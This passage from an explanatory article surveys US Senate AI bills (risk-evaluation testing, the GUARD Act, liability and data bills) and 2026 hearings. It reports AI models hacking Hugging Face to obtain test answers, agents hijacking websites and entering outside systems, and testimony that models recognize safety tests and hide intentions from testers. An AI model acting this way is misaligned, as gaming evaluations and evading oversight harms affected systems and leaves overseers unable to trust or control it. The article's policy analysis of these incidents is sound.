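This is 20 percent above the threshold, so the company would have to participate. If it ignored the program and kept the model on sale for 90 days, it would owe at least $1 million a day, or $90 million in total. A full year would cost at least $365 million. A fine that large could ruin a small company. The largest developers could afford it, but the bill sets no maximum.

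Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

A model's design can also change the estimate greatly, because many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, the estimate would fall to 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the threshold. The formula also leaves out later training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, though that computation would presumably count under the bill.

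### What changed from the 2023 framework

The bill does not require a license. Its ban on deployment would serve part of the same purpose, since a company would have to deal with the government before releasing a model, but the bill states no grounds on which the government could refuse a release. Licensing might return later through the secretary's plan.

The bill also omits the independent oversight body and the conflict-of-interest rules from the senators' 2023 framework. It would place the program in a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss, making the program less independent of the White House than the proposed body would have been.

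The bill would not give people harmed by AI a right to sue. Blumenthal and Hawley moved that proposal into separate legislation. They also dropped the framework's public disclosures. The bill calls for classified testing and does not require the department to publish anything, although Blumenthal said in a press release collected by Capitol Releases that the program would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises."

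The bill is more exact in other ways. It sets a numerical threshold instead of giving a single example, and it covers open models, which Harris had argued at the 2024 hearing should not be exempt.

The bill gives no reason for choosing the Energy Department. A likely reason is that it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The labs have supercomputers, weapons scientists and staff with security clearances, all useful for classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They have much less experience with civil liberties or the labor market, which the program would also have to assess.

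### Arguments for and against the bill

Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI," according to *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) in the libertarian magazine Reason. The magazine argued that the bill would take time and money away from keeping the United States ahead in AI, and objected to the mention of nationalization.

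The bill gives the department no explicit veto, and officials would only have to consider nationalization in their proposals to Congress. But Ball's concern about delay is reasonable. A secretary who wanted to stop a release could keep asking for more material, and the developer would risk a daily fine by going ahead. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and provides no right to appeal, and adding both would answer much of the objection.

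Dangerous systems may fall below the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations as training becomes more efficient. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it through a resolution that became law. This requirement would prevent the department from extending its own power over smaller companies, but it would also make the threshold very slow to change.

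Critics of choosing the Energy Department can point out that the Commerce Department already had a group of AI testers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share models with Commerce's AI Safety Institute before and after release. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, wanted Commerce to handle AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than inside the national security system, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). She was promoting her own bill, but the same objection applies to classified testing at Energy. Secrecy is useful when a test shows how to make a weapon, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the department was doing its job.

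The argument about China is harder to settle. Toner had told the subcommittee that China regulated its own AI industry heavily, lacked advanced chips because of US export controls and was far from overtaking the United States. She also thought sensible rules could make customers trust AI more. Her judgments were about 2024 and do not rule out delays from this bill. The deployment ban would apply, at least on paper, to Chinese as well as American companies that sold advanced systems in the United States, but it would be hard to enforce against a model that anyone could download from abroad.

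Saunders had also warned that a foreign government might steal an American company's best model. The bill could help if federal testers found weak security, but it could also create a new target by collecting several companies' model weights in one department.

Some supporters wanted the bill to go further. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, praised the mandatory disclosures and the attention to loss of control. But it said the bill left a gap because developers would not have to disclose anything before they started training a system or used it inside the company. The gap may be smaller than MIRI suggested. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run, so the secretary could arguably request information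 at that stage. The deployment ban, however, would not apply until the developer gave someone outside the company access.

### The incidents of 2026 and the call for a vote

This gap became important in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test of their hacking abilities, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Anthropic, Meta and Google also acknowledged that their models had entered outside systems during tests. In September, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

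Blumenthal and Hawley then wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote on their bill. They said the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could wreak havoc on computer systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, September 15, 2026).

The incidents were strong evidence that company testing could go wrong, but the bill would have addressed them only in part. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own evaluation, and a ban on deployment does not cover evaluations. A federal program might have found the models' hacking abilities earlier if it had already had access to the models. The bill would not have required OpenAI to secure its test environment.

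Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some informal testing, which he welcomed, and that he wanted "a little more process around it." But on September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had tremendous power over the companies. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, though, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg.

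Hawley's call for AI regulation at a hearing on September 30 put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China, though the Risk Evaluation Act does not propose one. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no solution ready for a vote.

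John Thune, the majority leader, preferred a bill he was writing with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from a Reuters report and said negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests.

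On paper, the leadership's draft would give the government a clearer power to stop a release than the Risk Evaluation Act would. It would also override state AI laws, while Blumenthal and Hawley's bill has no preemption clause. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, did not take part in the talks. She wanted independent testing and opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak.

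Other senators had their own proposals. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring a kill switch for AI, and Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence, but neither proposal had a timetable for a vote. On October 1, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had blocked Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, from passing a different AI safety bill.

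By late September the leadership's talks had also stalled. Cruz said he and Klobuchar had not reached an agreement and that any markup would have to wait until after the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

The Risk Evaluation Act is also before Cruz's committee, where neither Blumenthal nor Hawley has a vote. *S. 2938*, a page on the bill tracker LegisLetter, lists two cosponsors and no action since the Senate referred the bill to the committee the day it was introduced. Like KOSA, the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

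## Their bills and hearings on chatbots, training data and liability

Since 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley have also written two bills together on harms more familiar than loss of control. One concerns the personal data and copyrighted works that companies use to train AI. The other concerns AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or another personal relationship. Hawley has done more on his own, partly because he chairs two subcommittees. He has also sponsored liability bills with other Democrats.

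### Hawley's hearings in 2025

On July 16, 2025, Hawley's crime subcommittee held a hearing on the books AI companies had used to train their models. The witnesses included the novelist David Baldacci and Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing Meta over its use of pirated books. Hawley accused the industry of "the largest intellectual property theft in American history," according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025).

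In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta could train on books without permission because the training was fair use. But the judge in Anthropic's case found that the company had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The judge in Meta's case said authors with better evidence of lost sales might win.

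In September the subcommittee heard from parents whose children had been harmed after using chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after spending several hours a day with a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents say ChatGPT discussed methods with him, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. OpenAI has denied responsibility in court and argued that Adam misused the product.

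Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded documents from Sam Altman about ChatGPT's risks to teenagers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). He was already investigating Meta, whose internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta said it had removed the relevant passages after Reuters asked about them.

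Hawley wrote that more than 70 percent of American children were using AI chatbots (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). He may have been thinking of a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which found that 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. That figure does not cover younger children or show that all those teenagers were still using one.

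### The attempt to block state AI laws

Both senators opposed a 2025 attempt to preempt state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Hawley argued that states should be free to try different rules. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove its version of the moratorium, and Blumenthal and Hawley both voted for removal.

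In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states over their AI laws, and in 2026 his administration again asked Congress to override those laws, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Sen. Chris Murphy's office. Blumenthal rejected preemption in the negotiations over the Kids Online Safety Act too. Hawley's main liability bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and would let states keep or pass stronger protections.

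### The GUARD Act

Blumenthal and Hawley, joined by parents who had lost children, introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025. Blumenthal called the bill "one piece of what we think is necessary," according to The Washington Times (2025). Its first cosponsors included Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat.

The bill would ban companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18. Companies would have to check the age of every user, adults included, before letthem talk to a companion. As introduced, the bill called for a government ID or another reliable method, and a birth date typed in by the user was not enough.

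Chatbots would also have to tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The requirement is meant for cases such as a chatbot presenting itself as a licensed therapist.

The bill would make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer minors a chatbot that engages in sexually explicit conduct, or one that encourages them to kill or injure themselves or commit violence, according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office. The Record reported a maximum fine of $100,000 per violation.

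The criminal provisions could apply to any chatbot, but the ban covers only AI companions. Sewell Setzer used a service built for role-play and relationships, while Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general assistant. OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship, so the ban might not have kept Adam off it. The criminal provisions would still have applied if prosecutors could prove that OpenAI acted at least recklessly.

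The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Parents watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that companies facing heavy penalties "won't parse small distinctions" and would keep minors out. The bill's definition of a chatbot includes any system whose answers its developers have not fully written in advance, and critics told The Record that children could lose access to homework help or customer service. The ban covers only companions, and a homework assistant is not normally one. But many general chatbots are friendly and remember earlier conversations, so a cautious company might block teenagers rather than argue about the definition.

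Privacy groups object to the age checks. An adult who wanted to discuss their marriage or an illness with an AI companion might first have to give the company an ID or a face scan. The bill as introduced required periodic rechecks, which could be much less frequent than the check before every conversation that The Record described. But even one check would link a person's identity to very private conversations.

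At the committee meeting, Blumenthal predicted that companies would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to talk about the First Amendment and free enterprise. He told senators to listen to parents instead, and said "I'm done with 'trust us.'" This was a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it did not address the First Amendment objection.

The sponsors could cite a June 2025 Supreme Court ruling that upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. The ruling would help them defend age checks for sexual chatbots. It would help less with a ban on companions that only offer friendly conversation, because such conversation is not obscene and minors have free speech rights too.

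The committee's vote sent the GUARD Act to the full Senate. In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved a separate group of children's bills, some about chatbots, that conflicted with the package the House had already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Congress therefore has several competing proposals on the same subject. The GUARD Act will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it by then.

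### The bill on personal data and copyrighted works

The GUARD Act relies mainly on the government to punish companies. If a 15-year-old becomes attached to a chatbot that encourages him to hurt himself, and he is badly injured, his family needs a law that lets them sue the chatbot's maker for the cost of his treatment.

The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Blumenthal and Hawley introduced five days after the July 2025 hearing, would let people sue a company that used or sold their personal data or copyrighted work without clear, affirmative consent. The boy could sue under the bill if the chatbot's maker had trained a new model on his private messages without that consent, but he could not use it to claim for his injury.

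A company asking for consent would have to name every third party that would get the data. People could bring class actions, which would help when one person's messages are worth too little to justify suing alone. Courts could also order a company to stop.

The bill would make a greater difference to authors. A novelist who sues an AI company today has to overcome the argument that training is fair use. Under the bill, her case would be simpler because it would depend mainly on whether she had agreed to the use of her work. But AI companies train on billions of pages by people they could never contact individually. Wealthy companies could buy licenses from large publishers, while smaller ones might have to do without the material. Trump raised a similar objection two days after the senators introduced the bill, saying AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book a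 model learned from.

### The AI LEAD Act

The family's main claim would fall under the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced in September 2025 with Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee. The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. Hawley pointed out that parents can already sue a toy company if a faulty toy car hurts their child, and asked why AI should be different, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

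Families can already sue under state law, as Garcia and the Raines did, but they have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product and that its words are not protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Character.AI and its codefendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided either question. The AI LEAD Act would resolve nationwide whether a chatbot is a product.

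Under U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the text of the bill, the family could win by proving any one of four things:

- The company did not take reasonable care in designing the chatbot.
- It did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- It made a specific promise about the chatbot, such as that it was safe for teenagers, and the promise was false.
- The chatbot had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous, even if the company had taken all possible care. Lawyers call this strict liability.

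The family would also have to show that the failure caused the injury.

To prove the design defective, plaintiffs would usually have to describe a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. They might point to a competing chatbot that stops such a conversation and directs the user to a crisis line. They would not need an alternative if the court found the original design manifestly unreasonable.

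Several other rules in the bill would help the family. A company is normally not liable for failing to warn about an obvious danger, but courts would have to presume that the danger was not obvious to someone under 18. The company could not enforce terms of service that waived the boy's right to sue. Strict liability would also cover foreseeable misuse, which would weaken a defense like the one OpenAI has used against the Raines. The family would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, even if the injury happened before the bill became law.

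If a small company had built the chatbot on a larger company's model, the family could sue the model's developer. The small company would also be liable if it had substantially modified the model, or if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of US courts.

Proving causation would still be difficult. The company could argue that the boy had been depressed before he used the chatbot, and his family would need to show that the chatbot probably caused his injury. The company might also claim immunity under Section 230, a defense that the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have removed. A supporter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee said the AI LEAD Act would prevent a repeat of the mistake Congress had made with Section 230, but the bill's liability rules do not mention that law.

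Reason objected that companies would spend time and money on "bubble-wrapping" their products. It also quoted the bill's definition of harm, which includes emotional distress and a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Courts have long experience with emotional distress, but the second phrase is so vague that a company would struggle to know in advance what it covered.

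### Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

In 2026 Hawley extended his argument about defective products to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. On September 10 he used his position as chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management to open an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He sent Altman 16 questions and asked for answers by October 1, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

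Hawley called OpenAI's leaders "reckless" for not taking stronger action after the company's researchers learned that the agents had gone rogue. He complained that OpenAI had withheld important details from its published report and given outside investigators little access. He asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (CyberScoop, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively, published a detailed report and strengthened its security (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

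Blumenthal had written to Altman separately a day earlier. He said new evidence showed that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate their operations (Blumenthal, 2026). He also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit and more prone to deception. He wanted answers by September 24, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

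The letters overlapped, but Hawley was more interested in who should pay for the damage, while Blumenthal was more interested in whether outsiders could check the company's models.

### The hearing on AI agent attacks

On September 30, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The day before, AI executives had gone to the White House and signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding." Hawley said he had invited OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

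According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Hawley said he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks. He objected to AI companies asking for an antitrust exemption that would let them cooperate on safety, and he did not want them writing their own regulations. He had expressed the same fear of corporate power in 2023.

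He argued that AI agents are "a product," and that a company that makes one recklessly should be responsible if the agent crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. Blumenthal argued at the hearing for mandatory testing under the Risk Evaluation Act. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim of New Jersey, also said voluntary commitments were not enough.

Most of the other Republicans were more worried about China. Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party wanted "to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind. Like Hawley, Ashley Moody of Florida showed interest in new rules, asking about fraud, harm to children and how companies should report incidents.

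The witnesses gave reasons for both testing and liability. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, said models were increasingly able to recognize safety tests and would hide their intentions from testers. He wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development. This access would begin well before deployment, the stage at which the Risk Evaluation Act's ban applies.

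Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair business practices could already apply to some AI companies. Criminal law was harder to use, he said, because hacking laws often require proof of intent. If an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to, prosecutors may be unable to find a person who intended the crime. Ohm suggested strict liability when such an attack causes death or serious physical injury.

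### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act is meant to fill that gap. On October 1, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced it. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

Under a bill proposed by US senators, people who deploy an AI agent would be liable if they knew it could recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and they failed to take reasonable precautions. Both could face civil suits and criminal charges, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the US Justice Department, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Murphy said executives might go to jail.

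In a case like the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have struggled to deny knowing that its models could hack, because it was testing them for that. The dispute would have been over whether its precautions were reasonable. The bill could therefore apply to accidents during a company's own tests, which the Risk Evaluation Act's deployment ban does not cover. The bill would not help the family in the earlier example, whose son was hurt by conversations.

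The "should have known" standard is common in negligence lawsuits but unusual as a basis for serious crimes. It could send an executive to prison for misjudging a risk that experts also find hard to predict. A narrower bill could keep that standard for civil suits and require proof of recklessness for criminal charges.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, also favor liability over regulation, but they argue that existing law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. On October 9 the Trump administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might be too weak, and that few precedents show how to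 divide blame between an agent's developer and its user. Their doubts support Hawley's case for writing the rules into a statute.

### Where the two senators differ

The two senators differ mostly in how much they emphasize liability or testing. Hawley is the lead sponsor of the testing bill, and Blumenthal cowrote the bill that would let people sue over their data. Each approach partly covers a weakness in the other. Lawsuits can compensate a family or a hacked company, and the threat of them may make developers careful, but they come after the damage. No court could compensate everyone hurt by a catastrophe, which is a strong reason to test the most powerful systems beforehand. But testing would do little for the family of a teenager harmed by an ordinary chatbot that had passed every test for weapons and loss of control.

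Hawley and Blumenthal gave different reasons for supporting the data bill. When they introduced it, Hawley said AI companies were "robbing the American people blind" and that the bill would help working people whose livelihoods were at risk. Blumenthal described it as a way to put "consumers back in control of their data."

In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, Hawley said the AI revolution was working against the working man's liberty and worth. He partly blamed transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, which he thought was popular among technology leaders. In November 2025 he and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. The bill is modest compared with his criticism, since it would only collect information.

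Blumenthal worries about jobs too, but he usually talks about AI as an unsafe product that the government should check before people use it. At the GUARD Act vote, he described his work with Hawley as an attempt to provide "safety and efficacy," the standard new medicines must meet. His main separate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, also concerns how safely products are designed.

In October 2026, Blumenthal and Hawley asked Google to explain how it was marketing AI to children in classrooms, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Josh Hawley continues push against AI companies' inroads into schools* (2026). Hawley was also promoting legislation on data centers and license-plate technology.
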